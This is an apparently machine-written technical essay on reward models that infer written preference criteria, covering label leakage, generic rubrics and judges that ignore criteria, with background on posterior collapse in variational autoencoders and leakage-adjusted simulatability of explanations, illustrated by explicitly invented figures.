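# When inferred preference criteria are empty: label leakage, posterior collapse and generic explanations

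## Inferred criteria and three ways they can be empty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Some newer reward models first infer a latent criterion, an unobserved standard that would explain why people preferred one response to the other, and then score responses by it. The criterion may be a vector of numbers or a piece of text; a text that lists requirements is called a rubric. A criterion can seem reasonable without helping to determine which response is better. It may restate which response was preferred, it may be too general to favour either response, or the model that judges the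 responses may ignore it.

### What a preference label leaves out

Preference criteria are inferred from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and a label $l$, which is A or B depending on which response an annotator preferred. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper (this example and all its figures are invented). Response A advises sliding a folded tea towel under the stain, dabbing with cold water and a little wool detergent, and drying the jumper flat. Response B is longer, with numbered steps, and recommends a hot soak with bleach. The annotator picks A.

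The usual way to turn such pairs into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a number $r(x,y)$, the reward, and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(l = A \mid x, y_A, y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts $r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to both jumper answers would not change any prediction, so a raw score means little by itself. The textbook therefore recommends checking a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration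 and its downstream effects.

The label doesn't show why A won. The annotator may have known that bleach destroys wool, or she may like short answers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that preference data is hard to audit because each record holds a decision and omits the rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, imagine an ideal list of quality dimensions for each comparison (accuracy, coherence, politeness, length), each with its own weight, and treat the reward as an approximation to the weighted sum. Because the label doesn't show which dimensions mattered most, a Bradley-Terry model relies on regularities across the dataset. If winning responses tend to be detailed, the model gives detail more weight everywhere, including on prompts where it is irrelevant.

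People who oversee a model may not endorse those regularities. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. A reward model can learn this preference from its training pairs, and nobody will find it by reading the weights, which is why it is appealing to have the grounds for the preferences in writing.

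Two models share the work. The generator infers the criterion $z$, and the judge compares or scores the responses with $z$ at hand (when $z$ is a vector, the usual names are encoder and decoder). *EvoLM* (2026), a method that trains a rubric generator together with a language model, keeps the Bradley-Terry form and lets the criterion into the score:

$$P(l = A \mid x, y_A, y_B, z) = \sigma\big(J(x, z, y_A) - J(x, z, y_B)\big)$$

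Here $J$ is the score that the judge gives a response under criterion $z$. Some other systems don't use scores. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the rubric in an LLM judge's prompt and ask only for a verdict on the pair.

During training, the generator is often given the whole pair and its label. It may then write a criterion that only restates the label, because that is the easiest way to explain a known answer. A new pair has no label yet, so its criterion must either carry over from older pairs or come from a generator that has learned to write criteria without labels.

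In training, the judge's score becomes the reward, so the language model drifts towards whatever actually raises that score. People read the criterion to audit the reward, and if the criterion is empty, they approve a text that had no effect on the score.

### Restated, generic, ignored

Suppose that four generators each explain the jumper pair with one criterion:

- "Response A is the better answer."
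- "The answer should mention a folded tea towel under the stain."
- "Be clear and helpful."
- "The treatment has to be safe for wool: no heat, no bleach, no hard rubbing. This outranks completeness."

The criterion "Response A is the better answer" restates the label, so a judge that follows it will pick A without using the responses. The tea-towel criterion reveals the label indirectly, because only one of the two responses mentions a tea towel and the judge can find the winner by matching text. Both are cases of label leakage, in which the criterion identifies the preferred response but gives no standard for choosing it.

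Designers know that copied details are a risk, but they disagree about how to handle them. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), the generator can see both the preferred and the rejected response, and its prompt allows topic-specific observations only as temporary notes. A final rubric that still contains names, places or numbers counts as invalid. Xie and colleagues instead defend instance-specific details as anchors from which a judge can reason by analogy. The jumper example suggests that both are partly right. The wool criterion is full of specifics, and heat and bleach would matter in other answers to the same question, whereas the tea towel is useful only for this pair. A ban on specifics removes the tea towel but may well remove the bleach too, leaving the generator with something like "be clear and helpful".

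A criterion is generic if a judge that has it decides no better than a judge that has none. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists among its failing examples a rubric that awards ten points if "the summary is clear and sufficiently detailed", with no checklist, threshold or example to define those words. Its passing example, for an email that declines a meeting, awards points for declining and proposing another time. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing reusable rubrics, illustrates how a vague criterion can fail. Under "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window, although the policy allows 30 days for electronics.

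Generic criteria are common in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports. Three LLM judges applied 14,450 candidate requirements to ten reports per query. They agreed with one another on all ten reports for 3,687 of the requirements. Of those, 1,087 did not separate any report from the others, in 1,056 cases because every report passed. A requirement that every report meets may still be a good one (readers do want reports that stay on topic), but it cannot settle a comparison. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence here that a criterion is informative, since judges can easily agree on one that every report satisfies.

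Whether a criterion is generic depends on the judge as well as on the wording, because a criterion adds little if the judge already applies it. Findeis and colleagues built synthetic datasets of 30 pairs from known principles. One used the principles that truthful, helpful and polite answers should win. GPT-3.5-Turbo, told only to pick the best output, already agreed with those labels so closely that inferred principles could add little. Another used preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream, and there the inferred principles raised agreement notably.

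The third failure is in how the judge uses the criterion rather than in the criterion's text. A judge can receive the wool criterion, repeat it in its reasoning, and still choose the long numbered answer it would have chosen without it. When the criterion is a vector, this is called posterior collapse, a term from work on variational autoencoders. Their training objective (the evidence lower bound) can be high even when the decoder predicts without its latent variable. LLM judges usually ignore a criterion only in part. Clifford and colleagues argue that where principles are vague or in conflict, the judge relies on its own background preferences, so some of the accuracy of a judge with a list of principles comes from the judge itself.

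Results from Roy and colleagues fit that picture. They compared seven rubric sets, averaging from about three to about twenty-six criteria, on held-out preference pairs. With the judge and prompt template held fixed, the accuracy of the best and worst sets differed by at most 5.2 percentage points. Two of the sets were what they call universal but shallow: their criteria applied more often to prompts from other datasets than to prompts from the dataset they were meant for. Yet both predicted preferences better on average (67.5% and 68.2%) than the far more distinctive set produced by the PReMISE discovery step (65.0%). Most of the accuracy may have come from the judges rather than the rubrics, or the differently worded rubrics may have captured the same few real standards. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

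Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the others. Hiding the label from the generator does not prevent generic criteria such as "be clear and helpful", which any generator can write without seeing the label. Making a criterion more specific has no effect if the judge ignores it. If the judge follows criteria more closely, a criterion that leaks the label, such as "Response A is the better answer", does more damage.

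### What a criterion gives away and what it adds

Two quantities from information theory make the distinction exact. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label that is A with probability $p$ it is

$$H(l) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.88 bits for odds of 70 to 30, zero for a certainty. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, when one learns something else:

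$$I(l; z) = H(l) - H(l \mid z)$$

where $H(l \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $z$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Suppose a coin flip decides which response appears as A. (Datasets commonly store the preferred response first, so the order has to be randomised deliberately. Clifford and colleagues remove position effects by swapping the two responses and flipping the votes.) The label then starts with one bit of uncertainty, which a genuine standard cannot reduce on its own. "Safe for wool", for example, favours neither A nor B until somebody reads the responses. Any $I(l;z)$ above zero is therefore leakage, and "Response A is the better answer" leaks the whole bit.

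Real rubrics show subtler signs of leakage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined rubrics from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, where a judge decides whether an answer meets a criterion. The wording of the rubrics correlated with the judges' labels even without the answer. Some of this correlation may not come from leakage, since answers fail a demanding criterion more often whoever wrote it, and the random-order argument does not apply to labels on single answers. By then, researchers on machine explanations had spent several years building metrics for such leakage.

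Low leakage is only half of what one wants from a criterion. The useful part is what $z$ adds for someone who has already read the prompt and both responses:

$$I(l; z \mid x, y_A, y_B) = H(l \mid x, y_A, y_B) - H(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)$$

"Be clear and helpful" correctly scores close to zero on this measure, but the score is easy to inflate on the pair the generator worked from. "Response A is the better answer" removes all the remaining uncertainty. The tea towel criterion does too, and it is a harder case because its leakage was zero. Nobody can tell which response mentions a towel without reading them, but anyone who reads them can use the towel to identify the winner. A generator that has seen $l$ can therefore encode it in a criterion that reveals it only when combined with the responses.

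Testing the criterion on a new pair avoids this problem. Let $y'_A$ and $y'_B$ be two fresh answers to the jumper question, with a label $l'$ that the generator never saw. The relevant quantity is $I(l'; z \mid x, y'_A, y'_B)$, the information that the old criterion adds about the new label. If one fresh answer recommends boiling water and the other recommends cold water and blotting, the wool criterion is enough to choose between them. The tea towel criterion doesn't distinguish them, and "Response A" is right half the time.

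Neither quantity can detect a judge that ignores its criterion, because both describe the relation between the text and the labels. A criterion can give an attentive reader a substantial fraction of a bit of information about the label and still have no effect on a judge that does not use it. Detecting this requires examining the judge's verdicts.

### The example over 100 pairs

Suppose the invented example now has 100 prompts. Each prompt has a source pair, from which the generator writes a criterion, and a held-out pair of new responses. The order of responses within each pair is random. Without a criterion, the judge recovers 70 of the 100 labels in each set. In the last column, the judge labels each held-out pair using a criterion written for a different prompt.

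| Invented figures: correct verdicts out of 100 | No criterion | Source pairs | Held-out pairs | Held-out pairs, criteria shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the winner | 70 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| Copies a detail of the winner | 70 | 96 | 71 | 70 |
| "Be clear and helpful" | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Real standard | 70 | 83 | 81 | 69 |
| Real standard, judge ignores it | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Source-pair accuracy ranks the two leaking criteria above the real standard. It also fails to expose "be clear and helpful", because a decent criterion could also score 71 on difficult pairs. These failures matter because the consistency filter relies on the same measure, keeping a criterion only if a judge that uses it recovers the label of its source pair. *CDRRM* (2026) filters rubrics this way and trains its generator on those that pass. Xie and colleagues have the generator revise a rubric until it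 passes the same check or runs out of attempts, though they also test the final set on separate benchmarks. In the invented data, this kind of filter would keep 71 copies of "be clear and helpful". On the jumper pair, all four criteria pass, provided the judge would have picked A without them.

A verdict has only two possible values, so a correct one is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. Wang and colleagues studied judges that write a critique before their verdict, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare these critiques with those of human annotators. Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, the judge correctly prefers an answer on the French Revolution but calls both answers factually correct, although the human critique had found historical errors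 in the rejected one. The mismatch nearly vanished on mathematics problems, which are much harder to guess correctly. The exact rates are uncertain because "flawed" here means unlike the human critique, so a sound reason that the annotator did not mention could count as a flaw. The similarity measures that used Gemini also made errors, and were right between 80% and 94% of the time on 49 hand-labelled critiques.

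Held-out accuracy exposes restatement. With the criterion that names the winner, accuracy drops from 100% to 51%, well below the judge's unaided 70%, because the judge now follows an instruction that belongs to a different pair. With the criterion that copies a detail, accuracy falls to 71%, because neither new answer mentions that detail and the judge decides as it would have without the criterion.

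Detecting a generic criterion requires comparing the judge's accuracy with and without it. A held-out accuracy of 70%, for example, shows no benefit from the criterion if the judge already reached 70% without it. Roy and colleagues include this comparison in their audit. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest of their three judges, their own preference-tuned rubric did worse than no rubric. By contrast, Xie and colleagues report that criteria derived from just 70 preference pairs in other datasets improved Qwen3-8B's score on the benchmark RewardBench2 by 6.5 points over the same model without a rubric.

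The real standard raises accuracy on the held-out pairs by 11 points, to 81%. No criterion should be expected to reach 100%, because the labels are judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A perfect score would be a reason to look for leakage. If we generously assume that the verdicts capture everything the judge's inputs reveal about the label, the standard lowers the remaining uncertainty by 0.18 bits, from 0.88 to 0.70. With only 100 pairs, chance alone moves accuracy by four or five points, so 69%, 70% and 71% are effectively the same result. Roy and colleagues used 3,000 held-out pairs for each dataset.

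Shuffling criteria across prompts can show whether the judge uses them. When the real criteria are assigned to the wrong prompts, accuracy falls from 81 to 69, which shows that the judge had been using them. A judge that ignores its criterion stays at 70 whatever text it receives. Accuracy would also stay the same after shuffling, but above 70, if a real criterion applied to every prompt, such as "prefer the answer that invents nothing". The test cannot assess "be clear and helpful" because every prompt has that same criterion before and after the shuffle.

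The rows for the generic criterion and the ignored one still look the same in every column. Reversing the criterion distinguishes them. Under "be obscure and unhelpful", an attentive judge should reverse most of its verdicts and be right about 30 times, while a judge that ignores the text will still be right 70 times.

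## 2015 to 2021: Why a strong decoder ignores its latent variable

Posterior collapse first became a problem in variational autoencoders (VAEs), models that learn to generate data such as images or sentences from a short hidden code. Kingma and Welling introduced them in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE has an encoder, which infers a code $z$ from a data item, and a decoder, which can use $z$ to reproduce the item. A reward model with a latent criterion divides the work in a similar way. From 2015 on, researchers repeatedly found that a decoder that can predict the data well without $z$ learns to ignore it. They disagreed about whether the cause was the training procedure, the objective or the model.

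### Reconstruction minus KL divergence

Let $s$ be a data item, such as a sentence. The model assumes that the code $z$ comes from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, and that the decoder produces $s$ with probability $p(s \mid z)$. Training should make the observed sentences probable, but computing $p(s)$ exactly would require integrating over every possible code. The encoder avoids this by outputting the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian $q(z \mid s)$ that favours codes likely to have produced $s$. The decoder receives a random draw from this Gaussian.

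The objective needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log q(z) - \log p(z)\big]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Bayes' rule gives $p(s) = p(s \mid z)\,p(z)/p(z \mid s)$ for any code, where $p(z \mid s)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the decoder and prior imply for $s$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid s)$, and averaging over codes drawn from the encoder yields

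$$\log p(s) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(s \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s) \,\|\, p(z)\big) + D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s) \,\|\, p(z \mid s)\big)$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it is never negative, so the other two together are a lower bound on $\log p(s)$. Training maximises this bound, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder recovers the sentence from its code. The second term penalises codes that depart from the prior. According to the tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020), Kingma and Welling interpret it as a regulariser. Without this term, the encoder would shrink its standard deviations to almost zero and store each training sentence as an isolated point.

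Averaged over the data, the KL term equals the mutual information between $s$ and $z$ plus the divergence of the encoder's overall distribution of codes from the prior. The average KL penalty, in nats, is therefore at least as large as the information the code carries about the sentence.

### Paying for information the decoder already has

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues built a VAE for sentences, hoping that $z$ would capture style and topic. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time. In nearly every training run, the KL term fell to zero and the decoder became an ordinary language model.

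The decoder is autoregressive, so it predicts each word from $z$ and all the words before it. Any distribution over sentences factorises into next-word predictions, so a powerful enough decoder can match the data without $z$. If it does, then $p(s \mid z) = p(s)$ for every $z$, and by Bayes' rule the true posterior $p(z \mid s)$ is just the prior. The encoder's output then affects only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $q(z \mid s) = p(z)$. Putting information into $z$ would increase the KL term without improving reconstruction. A decoder that used $z$ couldn't beat this solution either, because the average ELBO cannot exceed minus the entropy of the data, and the collapsed model already attains that bound.

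A small invented dataset illustrates these accounts. It has two equally common washing labels, "wool cold" and "cotton hot". The latent variable $z$ takes two values, each with prior probability one half. The strong decoder, unlike the weak one, conditions on the first word when it predicts the second.

| Invented figures, in nats per label | Reconstruction | KL | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong decoder, $z$ ignored | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
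| Strong decoder, $z$ gives the fabric | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Strong decoder, imprecise encoder | −0.47 | 0.37 | −0.84 |
| Weak decoder, $z$ ignored | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Weak decoder, $z$ gives the fabric | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Using the code lowers the strong decoder's prediction loss by 0.69 nats but adds a KL penalty of 0.69 nats, so the total loss is the same as when the decoder ignores it. In the third row, the encoder gives the right code a probability of 90% when the true posterior gives it 99%, and that mismatch alone makes using $z$ worse than ignoring it. Without the code, the weak decoder has to guess both words, so the same code lowers its prediction loss by 1.39 nats.

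Real sentences show the same pattern. Bowman and colleagues compared a plain language model with a VAE on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus. The plain model's loss was 100 nats per test sentence and the VAE's was 101, of which 2 were KL. The code therefore added 2 nats of KL but reduced the word-prediction loss by only 1. When they hid all previous words from both decoders, the plain model's loss rose to 135 nats and the VAE's to 125, including 15 of KL, so the code reduced the word-prediction loss by 25 nats. The comparison slightly disadvantages the VAE because its figures are upper bounds, while the plain model's are exact.

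Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) started from the tie in the table in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*. They argued that a sufficiently powerful decoder should ignore $z$ even if the optimiser were perfect, whereas others had mostly blamed collapse on difficulties in optimisation. They treated the VAE as a way to compress data, in which a sender transmits the code and then whatever the code leaves unexplained. The expected message length, after subtracting the bits recovered from the randomness in the encoder's choice of code, equals the negative ELBO. It can't be shorter than the entropy of the data plus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Since practical encoders never match the true posterior exactly, using $z$ adds length to the message that ignoring it avoids.

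They called the consequence "information preference", meaning that whatever the decoder can model locally stays out of the code. Their remedy was to choose which inputs to withhold from the decoder. An image decoder conditioned on only a small window of neighbouring pixels can model texture alone, but it needs $z$ for the overall shape. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) objected that this wastes the power of autoregressive decoders, and instead also used the code to predict an auxiliary target. Because the model then incurs the penalty for storing information in the code anyway, even an unrestricted decoder gains by using it.

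### Early training and the lagging encoder

Bowman and colleagues had explained collapse by what happens early in training. The decoder picks up easy word statistics first, learns to disregard a code that is still mostly noise, and then passes almost no training signal back to the encoder. They tried two remedies. KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts at zero and rises gradually to one, so that the encoder can fill the code before it has to pay. Word dropout replaces some of the previous words with an "unknown" token while the decoder is learning, which makes the code more valuable. (Replacing all of them gives the decoder with no previous words described above.)

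Annealing alone was fragile. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) ran it five times each on Yahoo and Yelp texts, and the KL ended at 0.0 on both. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that annealing normally needs word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the KL vanishes once its weight reaches one. The collapse argument predicts this, since the final objective is the original ELBO, with the same trade-off between reconstruction and KL.

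Free bits change the objective permanently. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, divided the latent dimensions into groups and charged each group at least $\lambda$ nats, whether it used them or not:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(s \mid z)\big] - \sum_j \max\big(\lambda,\; D_{KL}(q(z_j \mid s) \,\|\, p(z_j))\big)$$

with the KL of each group averaged over a small batch of data. The first $\lambda$ nats are in effect prepaid, so a group gains nothing by staying empty. On small natural images, values of $\lambda$ from 0.125 to 2 improved the results. Kingma and colleagues also saw collapse as a trap in optimisation, in which the encoder's gradients are too noisy at first to lead it away from the prior.

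Junxian He and colleagues traced the collapse to an encoder that lags behind the true posterior early in training. They trained a small VAE on synthetic sequences and tracked the means of the encoder's distribution and the true posterior for 500 of them. Both means began near zero. The true posterior's mean then moved away, which means that the decoder had begun to use $z$, but the encoder's mean stayed where it was. Because the ELBO penalises disagreement between the two distributions, the decoder reduced the penalty by going back to ignoring $z$. To prevent this, the researchers updated the encoder repeatedly, often 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. They continued until the mutual information between sentences and codes stopped rising, which usually took fewer than five passes through the data.

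On Yelp, the repeated updates raised the KL from 0 to 3.4 and cut the loss per text from 358.3 to 356.9 nats. The objective was still the ordinary ELBO, so standard training had missed a better solution in this case. But the improvement was small. A language model with no latent variable scored 358.1 on Yelp, and on Yahoo it did marginally better than the new method (328.0 against 328.2). Training also took two to four times as long, which *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) raised as an objection.

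### Counting active units

A large KL term is poor evidence that a code is informative. An encoder that gave every sentence the same code, far from the prior, would have a high KL but carry no information. He and colleagues used the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant $\beta$, as one of their baselines. With $\beta = 0.2$ on Yahoo, it reached a KL of 19.1 nats, but its estimated mutual information was only 3.3. Their method had similar mutual information, 3.0, with a KL of 5.6, and predicted the texts better.

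Researchers therefore also count active units, following Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*. For each latent dimension $d$, one computes the encoder's mean for every data item and takes the variance of those means across the dataset:

$$A_d = \mathrm{Var}_{s}\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}[z_d]\big)$$

The dimension counts as active if $A_d > 0.01$. A dimension whose mean is 0.3 for every sentence is inactive, because the variance of its mean is zero. If the mean is 0.2 for half the sentences and −0.2 for the other half, the variance is 0.04 and the dimension is active. But if the encoder's standard deviation is 1, that dimension carries at most 0.02 nats. The count shows how many dimensions respond to the data, but is a poor measure of how much information they carry. It also measures only the encoder. The β-VAE had about 20 active units of 32 on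 Yahoo and still predicted the texts worse than a collapsed VAE did (332.2 nats against 329.0).

### Collapse without a strong decoder

Two later papers attributed collapse to the model itself. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a VAE whose decoder only multiplies $z$ by a matrix, adds a constant and allows for Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Dimensions of $z$ can collapse even with a decoder this weak. If $\sigma^2$ is fixed at a value larger than the variance of the data in some direction, the model fits better by treating that variation as noise than by using a latent dimension for it. Lucas and colleagues proved that for this model the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the exact likelihood $\log p(s)$, so the KL term can't be what traps the model in a collapsed solution.

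The remedy is therefore to learn the noise level along with the rest of the model. In the linear case, training can then escape the point where it would otherwise get stuck. In deep networks, learning the noise level helped less reliably. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits and called a dimension collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 10, about 90% of the dimensions collapsed. Learning $\sigma^2$ from a starting value of 10 reduced this to 74%. Collapse was not always a bad sign, since the model with the best ELBO had 48% of its dimensions collapsed, while fixing $\sigma^2$ at 0.001 kept every dimension in use and gave by far the worst ELBO.

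The most general account came from Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, first presented in 2021. They call a latent variable non-identifiable if, at the fitted parameters, the probability of the data is the same for every value of $z$. By Bayes' rule, this holds exactly when the posterior equals the prior, whatever the inference method or type of model. The result is close to restating the definition, but it directs attention to the likelihood. In one of their examples, the data has two separate clusters and $z$ should identify the cluster. One fitted model assigns a cluster to each value of $z$, while another lets both values generate the whole dataset. Both models reach the maximum likelihood, so the data gives no reason to prefer the one in which $z$ identifies the cluster.

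They rule out the second model in advance by building the decoder from one-to-one functions, so that different codes always give different distributions over the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the share of active units rose from 0.1 to 1.0 and the fit to held-out images improved. On Yahoo texts the share rose from 0 to 0.8, but held-out log-likelihood barely improved, from −519.7 to −519.5, even though the decoder now had to use its code. The guarantee covers only the exact posterior, so a poor encoder can still collapse, and training takes considerably more computation.

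Much of the disagreement is about whether, for the data and decoder in question, a solution that uses $z$ is better than one that ignores it. Where a better solution exists, as on Yelp, training has failed to find it, and a faster encoder can fix this. If the two solutions are equally good, better optimisation won't help, and the designer has to favour the use of $z$ by restricting the decoder, changing the objective or building in the dependence on $z$. None of these steps ensures that $z$ will hold the information the designer wanted.

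### A judge with two full responses and one bit to predict

The judge in a reward model is like the strong decoder. It reads the prompt and both responses in full, so it only has to reconstruct the label, which holds at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. In the invented example of 100 prompts, the judge had 0.61 nats of uncertainty per pair without a criterion. A criterion could remove at most that much, and the real standard removed about 0.12 nats. By comparison, the code removed 25 nats of uncertainty per sentence for the sentence decoder that saw no previous words.

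When encoding the real standard gains so little, the remedies for collapse can encourage label leakage. Suppose the encoder sees the label during training and $z$ encodes only the winner. With an even prior, this adds 0.69 nats of KL and reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.61, so it makes the plain ELBO worse. Free bits with $\lambda = 1$ doesn't penalize those 0.69 nats, so encoding the winner gains the full 0.61, about five times as much as encoding the real standard. The KL would be well above zero and the code would count as active, although it would be useless on a new pair.

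Word dropout transfers badly for a different reason. Hiding words from the judge would make it more dependent on the criterion, but a judge that can't see the word "bleach" can't apply a rule against bleach. Sharing one code among many pairs is more promising, because the penalty for the code is counted once while the code can improve predictions on every pair. At a gain of 0.12 nats per pair, 40 pairs that follow the same standard would offset a penalty of nearly 5 nats. Personalised reward models do this by inferring one vector from many of a user's choices, though some of them have collapsed too.

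## 2020 to 2024: Measuring explanations that give away the answer

An encoder that sees the label can satisfy its objective by storing the label in its code. Researchers found the same problem in natural-language explanations. They trained models to answer a question and explain the answer in a sentence or two, but the natural score for these explanations was highest when they only repeated the answer. Between 2020 and 2024 they developed several corrections to the score, which can also test whether a written criterion leaks a preference label.

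### Predicting an answer from its explanation

Most of this work used two tasks. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and a companion dataset, CoS-E, adds explanations written by people. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI.

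At first researchers scored a model's explanations by their word overlap with human ones. Hase, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) that overlap doesn't show whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour. If the correct answer is A and the model picks B, an explanation that argues for A will match the human text better than one that argues for B, even though the model didn't pick A.

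They measured simulatability instead: how much better an observer predicts the model's answer with the explanation than without it. With $x$ for the question, $a$ for the model's answer and $e$ for its explanation,

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{Acc}(a \mid x, e) - \text{Acc}(a \mid x)$$

where Acc is the observer's accuracy given whatever stands to the right of the bar. The observer can be a person or a trained model. If it predicts 70 answers out of 100 from the questions alone and 90 with the explanations, simulatability is 20 points. But the explanation "the answer is exhaustion" takes any competent observer to 100. No real reason can beat that, and a subtle one will usually do worse because the observer sometimes fails to follow it.

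Human explanations also often give away the answer. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a model to predict the correct answer from a human explanation without the question. For CoS-E, the model also saw the answer choices. It was right 97.7% of the time on e-SNLI and 84.8% on the first version of CoS-E. Adding the question raised those figures to only 98.7% and 90.4%.

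### Scoring leaking and non-leaking explanations separately

Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) uses an explanation-only predictor of this kind to sort explanations into two groups. Hase and colleagues trained a medium-sized language model, T5-Base, as the observer. During training they randomly removed either the question or the explanation, so the same network could later predict from both or from either one. An explanation counts as leaking, $k_i = 1$, if the observer predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and otherwise $k_i = 0$. Within each group they averaged the gain from the explanation, and then they averaged the two groups:

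$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[a_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[a_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of the group, and $\mathbb{1}[a_i \mid \cdot]$ is 1 if the observer predicts $a_i$ correctly from the listed inputs and 0 otherwise. In the invented example below, 80 of 100 explanations leak.

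| Invented figures | Explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | 0.225 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 12 | 0.100 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 90 | 0.200 |

LAS is the average of 0.225 and 0.100, or about 16 points, compared with a plain simulatability of 20. The 20 non-leaking explanations now have as much influence as the 80 leaking ones. The correction is only partial, because an explanation that states the answer still raises the score whenever the observer would otherwise have guessed wrong. Equal weighting limits this contribution to half of the total score.

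Hase and colleagues scored explanations written by humans and by four generators. Two generators wrote the explanation without knowing the answer, and two wrote it to fit a given answer. In each pair, one generator produced its explanation as a separate output, while the other passed it to a second model that read it before answering.

| Source of the explanations | CommonsenseQA: accuracy with explanation (%) | CommonsenseQA: LAS | SNLI: accuracy with explanation (%) | SNLI: LAS |
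|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
| Answer unknown, separate output | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |
| Answer known, separate output | 92.3 | −1.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Answer unknown, read before answering | 82.2 | 3.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| One explanation per possible answer, read before answering | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the generator that explained a known answer as a separate output gave the observer the highest accuracy, above the human explanations, yet its LAS was slightly negative. Knowing the answer did not in itself lower LAS, since on both datasets each generator that knew the answer had a higher LAS than its counterpart that didn't. Of the two generators without the answer, one wrote non-leaking explanations that misled the observer, and the other tended to leak on questions where the observer could already guess the answer, so its explanations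 could add little.

Differences of a few points in LAS mean little. On CommonsenseQA, the "answer known, separate output" generator scored −1.3, 0.3 and 6.3 across retraining runs with three random seeds. Replacing the T5-Base observer with RoBERTa-Large lowered the score for human explanations on SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1.

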